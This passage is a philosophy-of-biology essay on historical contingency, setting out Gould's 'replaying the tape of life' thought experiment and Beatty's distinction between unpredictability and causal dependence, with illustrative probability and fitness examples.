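# Historical contingency: Beatty's two senses and the formal accounts that followed

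## Gould's thought experiment of replaying the tape of life

Historical contingency is the idea that what happened in history did not have to happen. Historians apply it to wars and elections, and evolutionary biologists apply it to the forms of living things. The term covers two claims. One is that the same starting point might have led to a different outcome. The other is that the outcome depended on particular earlier events, and would have been different if those events had been different. The philosopher of biology John Beatty drew this distinction from a thought experiment by the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. He called the first the unpredictability sense of contingency and the second the causal-dependence sense.

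In *Wonderful Life*, Gould (1989) imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape, erasing everything after a chosen moment, and letting it run again to see whether the result resembles the original. If every replay resembles the actual history, then what happened more or less had to happen, but if the replays make sense and yet differ widely from one another, it did not have to. Gould thought this experiment would settle the most important question anyone can ask about the history of life, though he admitted that nobody can perform it.

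### The Burgess Shale and the replay

Gould drew on fossils from the Burgess Shale, a bed in British Columbia about 530 million years old. It preserves soft-bodied animals from shortly after the Cambrian explosion, the geologically rapid first appearance of many-celled animals with hard parts. Charles Doolittle Walcott, who found the bed in 1909, classed its animals as primitive members of groups that still exist. From the 1970s, Harry Whittington of Cambridge and two of his students, Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris, redescribed the fossils and found body plans that seemed to fit no living group. *Opabinia*, for example, had five eyes and a nozzle at the front. Gould counted more than twenty designs of arthropod (the group that now includes insects, spiders and crabs), four of which left descendants. He also counted perhaps fifteen other anatomies distinct enough to have founded major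 branches of the animal kingdom.

The few survivors may have been better built, in which case the same animals would survive in every replay. But Gould favoured the view that survival was more like a lottery, with different winners each time. He pointed out that if ten designs out of a hundred survive, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of survivors. This figure doesn't measure how probable each set is, and Gould granted that some groups may have had an edge. As a mechanism, he suggested that a mass extinction suddenly changes which features help a species survive, so its fate depends on features that evolved for some other purpose. For example, a fish perfectly adapted to water may die when its pond dries up, while a lungfish survives.

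Gould expected any replay to follow a path "radically different from the road actually taken". The Burgess animals included *Pikaia*, the first known chordate, the group that includes all vertebrates. If its lineage had died out, there might have been no vertebrates and no people.

Gould gave a smaller example using two groups of marine worms. Zoologists know about eight thousand living species of polychaetes, or bristle worms, but only about fifteen of priapulids, burrowing worms that live mostly in harsh or marginal places. In the Burgess Shale the two groups have about the same number of genera, and priapulids are much more abundant. Gould saw no reason why a replay could not end with priapulids widespread and a few polychaetes in marginal habitats, though he mentioned Conway Morris's observation that polychaetes evolved jaws only later, which may explain their rise. The example makes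 a good case that nobody could have predicted the outcome from the Burgess fauna. The claim that the outcome could have been different is stronger, and Gould tends to shift from one claim to the other.

Gould did not think that everything was contingent. He suspected that the origin of life on Earth was virtually inevitable, given the chemistry of the early oceans and atmosphere. Large organisms must differ in shape from their small relatives to keep the same relative surface area, and one can expect mobile animals to have matching left and right sides. On this view, physical law sets broad channels, and contingency governs the details within them, including nearly all those that people care about. He was less consistent about humans than his reputation suggests. In the preface he called the chance of anything like human intelligence in a replay "vanishingly small". Near the end of the fourth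 chapter he was still sure that *Homo sapiens* was a contingent detail, but wrote that he did not know whether some form of self-conscious intelligence was too.

Conway Morris had himself made a similar suggestion in 1985, writing that if the clock could be turned back, the successful body plans might have included relatives of the Burgess animal *Wiwaxia* in place of molluscs. He later became a leading critic, and American Scientist's *Cambrian Conflict* (1998) presented his book *The Crucible of Creation* as an assault on Gould's interpretation. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, holds that evolution is "remarkably predictable" because lineages so often arrive independently at similar forms, which suggests to him that life has few workable options. He accepts that chance decides some local results but thinks they matter little to the larger pattern.

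According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Macroevolution* (2019), Graham Budd, Allison Daley and others have since reclassified many of the strangest Burgess animals as early offshoots of groups that still exist, such as the arthropods. That reduces the number of wholly lost body plans and makes Gould's account less dramatic. It does not show that the survivors were bound to survive, which is the only question that matters for the thought experiment.

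### Causes, probabilities and the mechanisms of evolution

A cause is necessary for an effect if the effect would not have occurred without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the effect. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire but not sufficient, since most houses are full of oxygen and do not burn. Switching off the electricity at the mains is sufficient to put out a lamp but not necessary, because the lamp also goes out if the bulb fails.

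Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. If it is true, two coin tosses that are identical in every physical detail, including the movement of the air, must land the same way.

Probability can mean either a degree of belief or an objective chance, and the two are easily confused. Suppose a bag holds seven red balls and three black ones. Someone who has not looked inside may think red and black equally likely, so her degree of belief that she will draw red is 0.5. The chance of drawing red is 0.7, because it depends on the contents of the bag and the way of drawing. Learning what is in the bag would change her degree of belief but not the chance. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any chances between 0 and 1 if determinism is true, and the replay experiment raises the same question.

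A conditional probability is the probability of one event given another. The probability of B given A is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), where P(A) is greater than 0.

Much of the later work on contingency concerns cases in which an early event changes the probabilities of later ones. For example, a traveller has to change trains. Her first train is on time on 80 per cent of days, and on those days she makes her connection 90 per cent of the time. When the first train is late, she makes it 25 per cent of the time. Before she sets out, her probability of making the connection is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.77. Once the first train has come in late, the probability falls to 0.25.

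Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and that offspring inherit the variants. If birds find green beetles on brown bark more easily than brown ones, and beetles inherit their colour, brown beetles will tend to become more common. New variants come from mutation, a change in the genetic material. Biologists call mutation random in the restricted sense that the probability of a mutation occurring is in no way proportional to the advantage it brings (Beatty 1995, *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*). Mutations that are random in this sense can still have ordinary physical causes.

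Genetic drift is change in the frequency of gene variants due to chance in which individuals reproduce. A large jar of marbles, half red and half blue, can illustrate this. Someone draws ten marbles blind and fills a second jar in the same proportion as her draw. The probability of exactly five red is only about 25 per cent, so three times in four the second jar differs from the first. If she keeps drawing from each new jar to fill the next, one colour eventually disappears, although neither had any advantage. A second run from the same first jar may well end with the other colour. The process is slower with larger draws, which is why drift is fastest in small populations.

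### Beatty's earlier thesis about biological laws

Beatty's 1995 paper defends what he named the evolutionary contingency thesis, which is a claim about generalisations. It is easy to mistake for a claim about the replay, because he borrowed both the word "contingency" and the image of the tape from Gould. Beatty argued that every true generalisation about living things is either a piece of mathematics, physics or chemistry (or follows from these together with initial conditions), or is distinctively biological, in which case it describes a contingent product of evolution. Since laws of nature are supposed to be more than contingently true, he concluded that there are no laws of biology.

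Beatty used a stock pair of examples to show what more a law requires. No solid sphere of enriched uranium is a hundred metres across, and presumably no solid sphere of gold is either. A uranium sphere that size is impossible because it would exceed the critical mass, but the absence of such a gold sphere is an accident. Beatty put biological rules in the same class as the claim about gold. Under Mendel's first law, half of a sexual organism's eggs or sperm carry one member of each pair of genes and half carry the other. But genes influence the process that produces this even split, evolution can change those genes, and in many species some pairs of genes do split unevenly. A claim about the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions in the metabolism of oxygen-using organisms, can belong to chemistry or biology depending on its wording. It is a fact of chemistry that certain substances react in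 a certain way in the presence of certain enzymes, but oxygen-using organisms generally rely on those reactions as a result of evolution, and there are known exceptions.

In that paper, Beatty also distinguished a weaker and a stronger kind of contingency, which are different from the two senses he distinguished later. In the weaker kind, the conditions that made a trait common may change, so that the trait becomes rare. In the stronger kind, evolution can reach different outcomes from the same starting point even under the same selection pressures, which anticipates what he later called the unpredictability sense.

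Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, agreed that there are no empirical laws of evolution but rejected Beatty's argument for this claim. He replied that if a rule holds only because certain initial conditions once obtained, then there is a further generalisation, "if those conditions obtain, the rule will hold thereafter". Beatty's argument, he held, does not show that this further generalisation is contingent.

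Gould's thought experiment concerns whether particular outcomes, such as the survival of chordates, could have failed to happen. That question is separate from the dispute about laws, because a generalisation of Sober's kind could be as firm as any law of physics and still leave open whether its initial conditions had to hold.

### Two wordings of the replay

Gould described the experiment in two ways, one with the same starting point and one with a slightly different one, and he seems not to have noticed or minded the difference. In the preface, the tape plays again "from an identical starting point". Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, quotes the same phrase from page 278, where Gould wrote that "contingency precludes its repetition, even from an identical starting point". Wong also cites a 1979 letter in which Gould already spoke of starting again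 from the same initial conditions. But "Alter any early event, ever so slightly", Gould wrote on page 51, and evolution runs down a different channel. Both versions appear on page 289, where a replay "altered by an apparently insignificant jot or tittle at the outset" comes one paragraph before a million replays "from a Burgess beginning", with no alteration mentioned.

Two films illustrate the difference. *Run Lola Run* replays its story from an identical start. The heroine takes the same telephone call at the same moment in every version, and small accidents after the call lead to different endings. *It's a Wonderful Life*, from which Gould took his title, looks more like a replay from an altered start, since an angel shows George Bailey his town as it would have been had he never been born.

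The altered version is compatible with determinism, since different starting conditions can lead to different outcomes without any element of chance. The identical version is harder to reconcile with determinism, under which the same complete state of the world can have only one future. If identical starts can lead to different outcomes, either determinism is false or "identical" doesn't mean identical in every physical detail, but something looser, such as the same animals in the same seas.

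In *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, an essay for the blog *Extinct*, Beatty argues that Gould meant the replay to have an identical start. He cites a passage in which Gould begins his "key experiment" with the Burgess fauna intact and lets the extinctions happen afresh. Removing *Pikaia* from the start would show what depended on it, but not whether its survival was a matter of luck, which was the point of Gould's lottery. This reading is convincing for the Burgess case, but it does not account for the other passages. Wong allows that Gould may have thought the difference between an identical and an altered start unimportant.

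The difference between the two versions matters if they can give different answers. Suppose that the Burgess animals, exactly as they were, would have led to human beings in every replay, but that a slightly different fauna would not have. Or suppose that the same fauna sometimes leads to human beings and sometimes doesn't, and that slight changes to it don't affect how often. Gould's word "contingent" seems to fit both cases, for opposite reasons. Calling an outcome contingent may therefore mean that the same beginning could have ended differently, or that a different beginning would have.

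## Contingency as different outcomes from one starting point

In Beatty's notation for the unpredictability sense, a group of organisms starts in an ancestral state A and may evolve to either an outcome O or a different outcome O′. If both are possible, A is not sufficient for O.

The definition depends on what counts as the same starting state. Beatty requires indistinguishable ancestors in indistinguishable environments. If the environment changes, he says, it presumably changes at the same times and in the same ways in every replay, so a drought in the thousandth year of one would occur in the thousandth year of all. Replays can differ only in what happens to the organisms under those conditions: which mutations arise, in what order, and which of several equally fit forms die out. Biologists often use "contingency" more broadly. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism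 in evolution*, include both rare environmental disturbances and the order of mutations among the events that can make evolution unrepeatable. Under Beatty's conditions, an outside disturbance would affect every replay in the same way, so it could not by itself make them differ.

### The Cambrian lottery

Beatty takes one illustration from Gould's lottery among the Burgess designs. It assumes that all the designs were equally well adapted, though in different ways, and were equally likely to survive, so selection alone did not determine which survived. If ten out of a hundred designs survive each replay, then on average each design survives in one replay out of ten, and any two replays share one survivor.

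Gould's own mechanism for mass extinction gives the designs unequal prospects. If the pond dries up in every replay, his lungfish survives in every replay, even if nobody watching the full pond would have picked it as the survivor. A sudden change in what helps a species survive makes the survivors hard to predict from their earlier success, but it does not make the same starting point lead to different survivors.

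Whether the Burgess designs had equal prospects is also uncertain. Powell and Mariscal (2015) point out in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* that Gould inferred haphazard survival from the claim that no biologist could have predicted the winners. But the winners may have had an advantage that nobody has identified.

### The same mutations in a different order

In Beatty's other illustration, two populations start with the same pair of traits, X1 and Y1, in the same environment. Mutation can change X1 to X2 or Y1 to Y2, and either change is an improvement. In one population X2 happens to arise first and selection spreads it, which gives X2Y1. In the other, Y2 arises first, which gives X1Y2. The populations now differ, although selection favoured the same changes in both. The example requires neither an extinction nor equal fitness.

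Whether the difference lasts depends on how the two mutations interact. The table uses made-up figures for fitness, which here means the average number of surviving offspring relative to the original type.

| Traits | Fitness if the benefits add up | Fitness if the mutations clash |
|---|---|---|
| X1Y1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X2Y1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| X1Y2 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| X2Y2 | 1.09 | 0.98 |

If the benefits are additive, the order of the mutations makes only a temporary difference. Whichever mutation comes first, the other is still an improvement when it arrives, and both populations end at X2Y2.

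If the mutations lower fitness when combined, their order decides the outcome. In a population of a million with a single X2 carrier, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5 per cent each generation, so X2 spreads to half the population in about 280 generations and to nearly all of it in about 280 more. When Y2 arises later, its carriers have a fitness of 0.98, compared with 1.05 for the other X2 carriers, and selection removes it. In the other population Y2 spreads first, and selection removes X2 when it appears. Both populations have received both mutations, and each combination of traits has the same fitness in both, yet one ends at X2Y1 and the other at X1Y2. The second population ends with slightly lower fitness than the first and stays there because any single mutation would lower its fitness further.

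Biologists call this sign epistasis, meaning that whether a mutation helps or harms depends on which other genes are present. *Widespread Genetic Incompatibilities between First-Step Mutations during Parallel Adaptation of Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports it in yeast. Researchers combined mutations that had each rescued yeast from the antifungal drug nystatin, and found pairs in which each mutation was beneficial alone but harmful in the presence of the other, as in the last column of the table. The dose was high enough to stop growth, so the experiment captured only mutations that could rescue the yeast. The researchers suspect that mutations with such large effects are incompatible more often than those with small effects. The order of mutations may therefore matter less under milder selection.

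In *Mutational order* (1990), Mani and Clarke ran computer simulations of selection on a trait that varies by degree, as height does. Populations that began identical and faced the same selection diverged because different advantageous mutations arose and spread in each. Biologists call this mutation-order speciation when the populations diverge so far that they can no longer interbreed. *Ecological and Mutation‐Order Speciation in Senecio* contrasts it with speciation driven by different environments.

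Genetic drift also fits the definition. Beatty shows a simulation of a population of 100, without selection, in which drift leads from the same starting gene frequency to two different outcomes. He does not think Gould had drift in mind, and the mutation-order case does not depend on drift. Mani and Clarke found that in large populations, or under strong selection, mutational order can cause far more divergence than drift does.

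Different genes can produce similar abilities. Discover quotes a summary of work on TEM-1 β-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics, in which alternative series of mutations led to highly resistant forms. The outcomes differ if we compare the enzyme's genetic sequences, but might not if we compare only resistance.

Darwin's work on orchids, which Beatty discussed in 1995, provides a similar example. Darwin believed that the orchids shared a common ancestor and faced a common problem, getting insects to carry pollen from plant to plant, at first with much the same insects available. Different lineages evolved changes to different parts of the flower that attracted or trapped insects, so all achieved cross-fertilisation but by very different means. Beatty attributed these differences to chance variation and to what he called functional equivalence, the existence of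 several quite different ways of adapting to one environment. The orchids are weaker evidence than a laboratory population would be, because nobody can check how similar their starting circumstances were.

### Insufficient selection and sufficient explanation

The first population ended at X2Y1 because X2 arose first, selection spread it, and Y2 was harmful from then on. This is a good explanation, and selection is a large part of it. But the starting traits, the environment and the fitness of each combination do not determine the outcome, because all of these were the same in the population that ended at X1Y2.

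Beatty argues against the idea that selection in a given environment is enough to guarantee the outcome. He does not claim that the outcome has no causes or cannot be explained. McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, quote his remark that the unpredictability sense "is not tantamount to any mysterious sort of indeterminism". Gould held much the same view of explanation. The blog post *Replaying the Tape of Life* quotes him calling the course of evolution "subject to rigorous explanation, but utterly unpredictable".

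Whether an outcome counts as contingent can depend on when the replay begins. Either outcome is possible from X1Y1, but once X2 has taken over, a replay will almost always stay at X2Y1, because selection removes every single-step alternative. More generally, Powell and Mariscal say that an outcome is contingent only relative to a given initial set-up. The origin of complex cells might have been a fluke, for example, while some of what followed was bound to happen once such cells existed.

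### The dispute over the word "unpredictability"

The philosopher Derek Turner, who reads Gould as a theorist of random sorting among whole lineages, objects to Beatty's term "unpredictability". McConwell and Currie quote his complaint that unpredictability "depends on the epistemic limitations of humans". He proposes "causal insufficiency" instead.

Powell and Mariscal have a similar complaint about how Gould himself writes. About 66 million years ago an asteroid struck the Earth, the dinosaurs other than birds died out, and mammals spread into the space they left. Powell and Mariscal imagine an observer shortly before the impact who could foresee all of this and explain it from causes and laws of nature. They argue that the rise of the mammals would still be contingent, regardless of what the observer knew, because it depended on an improbable event that would be missing from the vast majority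 of alternative histories.

These critics are right about the word, which misleads in both directions. An outcome can be easy to predict and still fit Beatty's definition. If two kinds of mutation arise independently at constant rates a and b, the probability that the first kind arises before the second is

a / (a + b).

Suppose that, among mutations capable of spreading, X2 mutations arise 999 times as often as Y2 mutations. The probability that X2 comes first is then 0.999. A prediction of X2Y1 would nearly always be right, but the same starting point could still lead to X1Y2.

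An outcome can also be very hard to predict without being contingent in this sense. A chaotic system can be deterministic, yet tiny errors in measuring its starting state grow so fast that long-range forecasts fail. In *The conflation of “chance” in evolution*, Pence uses chaos to distinguish unpredictability from objective chance.

"Causal insufficiency" is the better name, but it leaves open how to describe the starting point, which can be insufficient under one description and sufficient under another. If the starting point is the total physical state of the world, it can be insufficient only if determinism is false. Beatty's remark about "mysterious" indeterminism suggests that in 2006 he did not want the idea to depend on indeterminism. In his later essay for *Extinct*, he is more open to real chance and doubts that Gould would have wanted to avoid a commitment to it.

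If a starting point is described coarsely, so that many detailed states count as the same one, it can lead to different outcomes even in a deterministic world. Pence describes a machine that tosses coins in such a world. It launches them with a range of speeds and spins, and the probability of heads is one half. The exact motion of any one coin determines how it lands, but the description "a coin tossed by this machine" does not. Similarly, two populations can have the same genes, size and environment, and differ only in the molecular details that determine which copying error comes first.

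If the starting point is described vaguely enough, almost any outcome counts as contingent. McConwell and Currie discuss the three-colour vision of many primates, which may have spread because it helped fruit-eating ancestors find ripe fruit. They argue that if the trait was heritable and had no disadvantages, selection was enough to spread it once it had arisen. If the description leaves out heritability, the outcome becomes open, even though selection alone spread the trait. They conclude that unpredictability in the philosophers' sense should be relative to a set of processes, so that an outcome may be unpredictable given the facts relevant to selection but predictable given more facts.

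That reading fits Beatty's argument best. He is asking whether selection is sufficient, so state A should include everything selection depends on: the traits already present, whether offspring inherit them, the environment with all its changes, and the fitness of each possible combination. If replays from A still differ, something besides selection made the difference. Mutation order therefore counts as a source of contingency, whether or not physics fixed which mutation would come first. The Cambrian extinction counts only if the designs were equal in fitness, or if something else, such as drift, could override their differences in fitness.

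The asteroid impact is a poor example of contingency in this sense. If the impact counts as a change in the environment, it happens in every replay, and the dinosaurs may die out every time. Powell and Mariscal reach a different conclusion because they compare a wider set of histories, most of which have no such impact.

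## Contingency as dependence on particular earlier events

The asteroid impact is a better example of Beatty's other sense. McConwell and Currie imagine shifting the asteroid slightly, so that it misses the Earth. Without the mass extinction, the mammals do not spread and human beings never evolve. The example requires only that a different earlier event would have led to a different outcome, not that the impact was a matter of chance.

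In Beatty's notation, an ancestral state A leads to an outcome O, and a different ancestral state A′ leads to a different outcome O′. Wong finds two claims in this causal-dependence sense. The first is that A was causally necessary for O, so O could not have occurred without it. The second is that if A had occurred in a different form, the outcome would have been different too. The first does not guarantee the second, since a house fire needs oxygen but would burn much the same if the air held very slightly more of it. Wong traces the second claim to Gould's description of a chain of events ending in E. Gould writes that E would not exist, or would exist only in a much altered form, if any earlier stage "had not occurred, or had transpired in a different way".

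Claims of this kind are counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something else had been the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* sets out the philosopher David Lewis's test for them. When A is possible, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some possible world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but without C. For the asteroid, the test considers a history as similar as possible to ours in which it misses. If the mammals do not spread in that history, their spread depended on the impact. A history in which the asteroid misses and a second one hits a week later is less similar to ours, so it does not count against the claim.

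### The marble and the whale

Beatty explains causal dependence by contrasting it with the case of a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble would end up there from any starting point inside the lip, so its position, in Beatty's words, "carries no trace of its past", and someone who finds it at rest cannot work out where it started.

If natural selection worked like the bowl, any ancestor placed in a given environment would eventually evolve into the same form. Gould thought it does not, and Beatty illustrates the point with whales and fish. Neither has legs, and swimming animals clearly do better without them. But the ancestors of whales had four legs and the ancestors of fish had none, so selection acted on different variations. Whales still have rudimentary pelvises, which selection has not completely removed.

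Gould attributes the difference to "historical constraints", features internal to a lineage's ancestors that limit the variations on which selection can act. Selection can spread a variant only after it has arisen, and which variants can arise depends on the genes and bodies already there. Wong repeats an example from the biologists Krebs and Davies: zebras cannot evolve machine guns against predators, however useful these would be, because they do not inherit the right genetic material.

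Beatty says that the *exact* outcome of whale evolution depends on the ancestral state. The word "exact" matters because a single animal can have some features that depend on a particular ancestry and others that do not. The whale's pelvis depends on its ancestry, but its absence of legs behaves rather like the marble, since lineages with and without legged ancestors both ended up legless.

### How the two senses combine

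Let F(A) be the set of outcomes that can follow from a starting state A, and let O be the outcome that occurred. O is contingent in the unpredictability sense if F(A) contains at least one other outcome. It is contingent in the causal-dependence sense if O is not in F(A′), where A′ is some relevant alternative to A. If O can follow from both states but is less likely from A′, the dependence is probabilistic, as in the later accounts of path dependence. There are examples of outcomes that meet both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither.

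| | The starting state makes no difference | The starting state makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Only one outcome can follow from each starting state** | A marble in a bowl with one well | A marble in a bowl with two wells |
| **More than one outcome can follow from the same starting state** | A fair coin, tossed with either face up | Bacteria that evolved to feed on citrate |

Wong extends an analogy from Sober to a bowl with two wells. A marble always ends in the well on the side where it is released, so the outcome depends entirely on the starting point and involves no chance.

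An idealised fair coin is equally likely to land heads or tails whichever face is up at the start, so the result is uncertain but does not depend on the starting position. Wong describes an abstract process of the same kind, in which an early event leads to one of two intermediate states and the final outcomes are equally likely from both.

The bacteria meet both conditions. Twelve populations of *E. coli* started out identical and lived in the same conditions, and after 31,500 generations one of them had evolved the ability to feed on citrate. When researchers thawed frozen ancestors of that population and let them evolve again, the ability reappeared in some replays that started from ancestors later than about generation 20,000, but in none that started from earlier ones. The ability depended on something that had happened in that lineage but not in the others.

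The two senses are easy to confuse. Beatty's example is a study of Caribbean lizards by Losos and colleagues, which opens with the idea that unique past events strongly influence later evolution. It then states as a corollary that repeated occurrences of an evolutionary event would have radically different outcomes. This does not follow if the repeats have identical starting points, as the bowl with two wells shows. Losos told Beatty in 2004 that he had meant replays from different starting conditions, because real environments are at best similar, never identical.

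Beatty also offers a combined definition, on which a sequence of events is historically contingent if the prior states are "necessary or strongly necessary" for the outcome but insufficient for it. Since necessity does not normally come in degrees, "strongly necessary" is perhaps best read as meaning that without the prior states the outcome would have been very unlikely, though not impossible. Beatty says that a combined notion is prominent in the philosophy of history. He still treats the two senses separately, because he finds a different criticism of natural selection behind each, and because researchers who test Gould's views sometimes test one and sometimes the other.

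The two halves of the definition are somewhat in tension. Random mutation makes the future partly independent of the past, while historical constraints tie the future to it. But both rule out the idea that selection in a given environment will produce the same result whatever the ancestors were like.

Mutation order can produce both kinds of contingency. In the example of the clashing mutations, the starting state X1Y1 does not determine whether a population becomes X2Y1 or X1Y2, and what happens afterwards depends on which it becomes. In a footnote, Beatty suggests that such differences may compound, through further mutations and their interactions with other traits, until selection has quite different variations to act on in the two lineages. The chance order of the early mutations would then constrain how each lineage could later evolve.

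### Whether a dependent outcome can be inevitable

The main objection to the causal-dependence sense is that an outcome can depend on an earlier event and still have been bound to happen. Wong makes the objection by drawing on a distinction from the philosophy of history, which he credits to Ben-Menahem (2009), in *Historical Necessity and Contingency*. Whether a cause was necessary for its effect is one question, whether it was sufficient is another, and whether the cause itself had to occur is a third. The argument can be set out in steps:

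1. An outcome O is contingent in the causal-dependence sense if an earlier state A was necessary for it and a different state would have led to a different outcome.
2. That A was necessary for O implies nothing about how likely A itself was. A may occur in every replay.
3. If A occurs in every replay and always leads to O, then O occurs in every replay.
4. So an outcome can be contingent in the causal-dependence sense and also inevitable.
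5. But a contingent outcome is one that could have been otherwise.
6. So causal dependence is not enough to make an outcome contingent.

Wong illustrates this with the two-well bowl and a right-handed person who nearly always releases the marble on the right. If she does so 99 times in 100, the marble ends in the right well 99 times in 100. If she tossed a coin to choose the side, it would end there only half the time. The bowl is the same in both cases, and the marble's resting place depends just as much on the side of release. Only the probability of the starting point has changed. That probability is part of what Wong calls trajectory propensity, the probability that a system follows a given course of events. Similarly, in biology, wings might require a particular body plan, and that body plan might appear in every replay.

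The argument is valid as far as step 4, though step 3 requires that A always leads to O. If A always occurs but only sometimes leads to O, then O can fail to occur because A is insufficient for it. This is contingency in the unpredictability sense.

Step 5 is easier to dispute. A worker's bonus may be contingent on her turning up every day, even if she is so reliable that there was never any doubt she would get it. Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, takes Beatty's causal-dependence sense to be about what an outcome is "contingent upon". He notes that an outcome can be contingent in this sense and still be predictable in principle from any given set of starting conditions. On that reading, Wong has shown only that being contingent *on* something is different from being contingent.

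Wong defends step 5 by appealing to the debate between Gould and Conway Morris. Gould expected a different outcome in both versions of the replay, while Conway Morris set out to show that humans were inevitable. If contingent outcomes could also be inevitable, Conway Morris would have been attacking a straw man. Dresow (2023), in *Stray Thoughts on Contingency Following the MBL-ASU History of Biology Seminar*, likewise holds that to call an outcome contingent is to say at least that it could have been otherwise. He adds that in discussions of evolution the word also carries "a whiff of improbability". This seems right as an interpretation of Gould, because the replay was supposed to show whether history could have gone differently, and facts about which events depended on which do not settle that.

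The objection rests on an assumption about which alternatives count. Wong calls an outcome evitable if it fails to occur in at least one of the cases under consideration. Causal dependence already requires an alternative state A′ from which O does not follow, so if A′ is among those cases, dependence implies evitability. Wong's conclusion holds only if A′ can be a state that we can imagine but that would never come about. That is a fair assumption about a person who never uses her left hand, but it is much harder to say whether legless ancestors of whales were ever a real possibility.

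### Requiring the earlier event to be unpredictable

Wong reports that Beatty later acknowledged, in a 2011 paper with Isabel Carrera, that causal dependence alone does not capture the chanciness of evolutionary outcomes. Beatty and Carrera proposed that an outcome is contingent if it depended on an earlier event that was itself unpredictable. This deals with the problem in step 2, because A can no longer be an event that occurs in every replay.

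The proposal differs from Beatty's combined definition of 2006, under which O might not occur even after A has occurred. Under the 2011 proposal, A might not have occurred, but once it has, O may be certain. If the person at the two-well bowl tosses a coin to choose the side, the marble's resting place meets the 2011 condition. It does not meet the 2006 definition if we take the release as the prior state, because a marble released on the right is sure to end up there.

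In his later essay for *Extinct*, Beatty reaches a similar view by considering the replay. He complains that starting the replay from an altered state leaves the alteration unexplained. He discusses an episode of *The Simpsons* in which Homer travels back to the age of dinosaurs. Homer swats an insect on one visit and treads on a walking fish on another, and each time he returns to a very different present. Beatty thinks that Homer goes back to the same point each time, rather than to an altered one, and that small differences then arise by chance and lead to large ones. The present therefore depends on these chance encounters as well as on its sensitivity to small changes.

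He also thinks the altered version raises a problem for determinists. To ask what would have happened without A, philosophers often imagine a world that matches ours exactly until just before A and then diverges. But if determinism is true, the earlier history and the laws of nature together guaranteed A, so the imagined world has to break those laws slightly, in what philosophers call a minor miracle. If there is real chance, no miracle is needed, because the same history could have continued with A or with A′.

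Beatty finds support in Gould's *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002), where Gould wrote that historical explanation appeals to the "specific contingencies of antecedent states", which, "if constituted differently, could not have generated the observed result". Beatty takes "contingencies" to mean happenstance. If so, Gould's sentence includes both requirements, that the earlier states were a matter of chance and that the result depended on them.

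This raises the question of whether there are two senses of contingency or one compound sense. Suppose that an earlier state S can lead by chance to A or A′, that A leads to O, and that A′ leads to O′. Then S can lead to either outcome, so O is contingent in the unpredictability sense if the replay starts at S. Any outcome that meets the 2011 condition in this way is therefore also contingent in the unpredictability sense, given an early enough starting point. The reverse is not true, since the result of a fair coin toss is uncertain but need not depend on anything that happened before the toss. Causal dependence also requires that a particular earlier event made a difference to the outcome.

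Gould's idea of contingency probably combined the two senses, but distinguishing them is still useful because evidence for one is often no evidence for the other. For example, the whale's pelvis is good evidence that whales would have been different if their ancestors had lacked legs, but it is no evidence that those ancestors might have lacked legs.

### The charge of triviality

Wong also calls causal dependence "somewhat trivial", since it means only that if the past had been different, the future would have been different too. An example from Dresow's essay illustrates this, though he does not use it to make this point. Two roads in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, are named after Chicago biologists who directed the marine laboratory there. If the ice sheet that formed Cape Cod had never reached Massachusetts, Woods Hole and its roads would not exist. The road names therefore depended on the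 ice sheet, but so did everything else in the town, so this dependence does not explain why the roads have those names and not others.

Beatty admitted that the dependence of outcomes on earlier circumstances might seem obvious, but said he meant it in a non-trivial way. His reason comes from the marble example. If some outcomes would have been the same from any starting point, then learning that a given outcome depended on its starting point is informative.

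This reply is good but needs a qualification. Even the marble depends on something earlier, because it would not be at the bottom of the bowl if someone had released it outside the lip or if the bowl had been upside down. Its final position is independent only of where inside the lip it started. If we allow any change to the past, every outcome depends on something, and the charge of triviality is correct. A claim of dependence becomes informative once it specifies the outcome, the earlier state and the alternatives to that state.

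Martin shows why this matters in a debate about science. Contingentists hold that physics, for example, could have been just as successful with quite different results, and inevitabilists deny it. Martin notes that even the strongest inevitabilist accepts that science depends on history in ways that don't threaten inevitabilism. If the United States had built the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, physicists might have identified the Higgs boson earlier, and in America instead of Europe. An inevitabilist can agree that the date and place of the discovery depended on funding decisions, and still deny that the particle's existence depended on them. The claim that science depends on history therefore does not distinguish the two sides, and Martin concludes that contingency is "a 'what' question, not a 'how much' question".

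Claims of independence can also become trivial. Martin reports a warning from the philosopher Ian Hacking about inevitabilists who count an alternative science as successful only if it shares our questions, instruments and starting assumptions. They will find that it gets the same results, but only because they have excluded the alternatives that might get different ones. Similarly, where a marble settles in a two-well bowl would seem not to depend on its starting point if we only considered releasing it on the right.

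## Experiments that measure the two senses separately

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the starting state, the alternatives to it and the outcome to measure. If populations with the same ancestor evolve under the same conditions and end up different, the ancestor was not sufficient for the outcome. If populations with different ancestors end up differing more than chance alone would explain, the outcome depended on the ancestor.

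Experimenters usually attribute differences among replicates to chance and differences among groups with different ancestors to history. Many reserve the word "contingency" for history. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, for example, applies it only to mutations whose benefit depends on earlier mutations. Beatty's unpredictability sense corresponds to what these papers call chance.

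### Dividing variation between chance and history

A made-up example illustrates the division. Two strains of bacteria, P and Q, differ in cell size. Researchers start three populations from each strain and let all six evolve in the same broth.

| Strain | Size at the start | Final sizes of the three populations | Mean final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 10, 12, 14 | 12 |
| Q | 14 | 18, 20, 22 | 20 |

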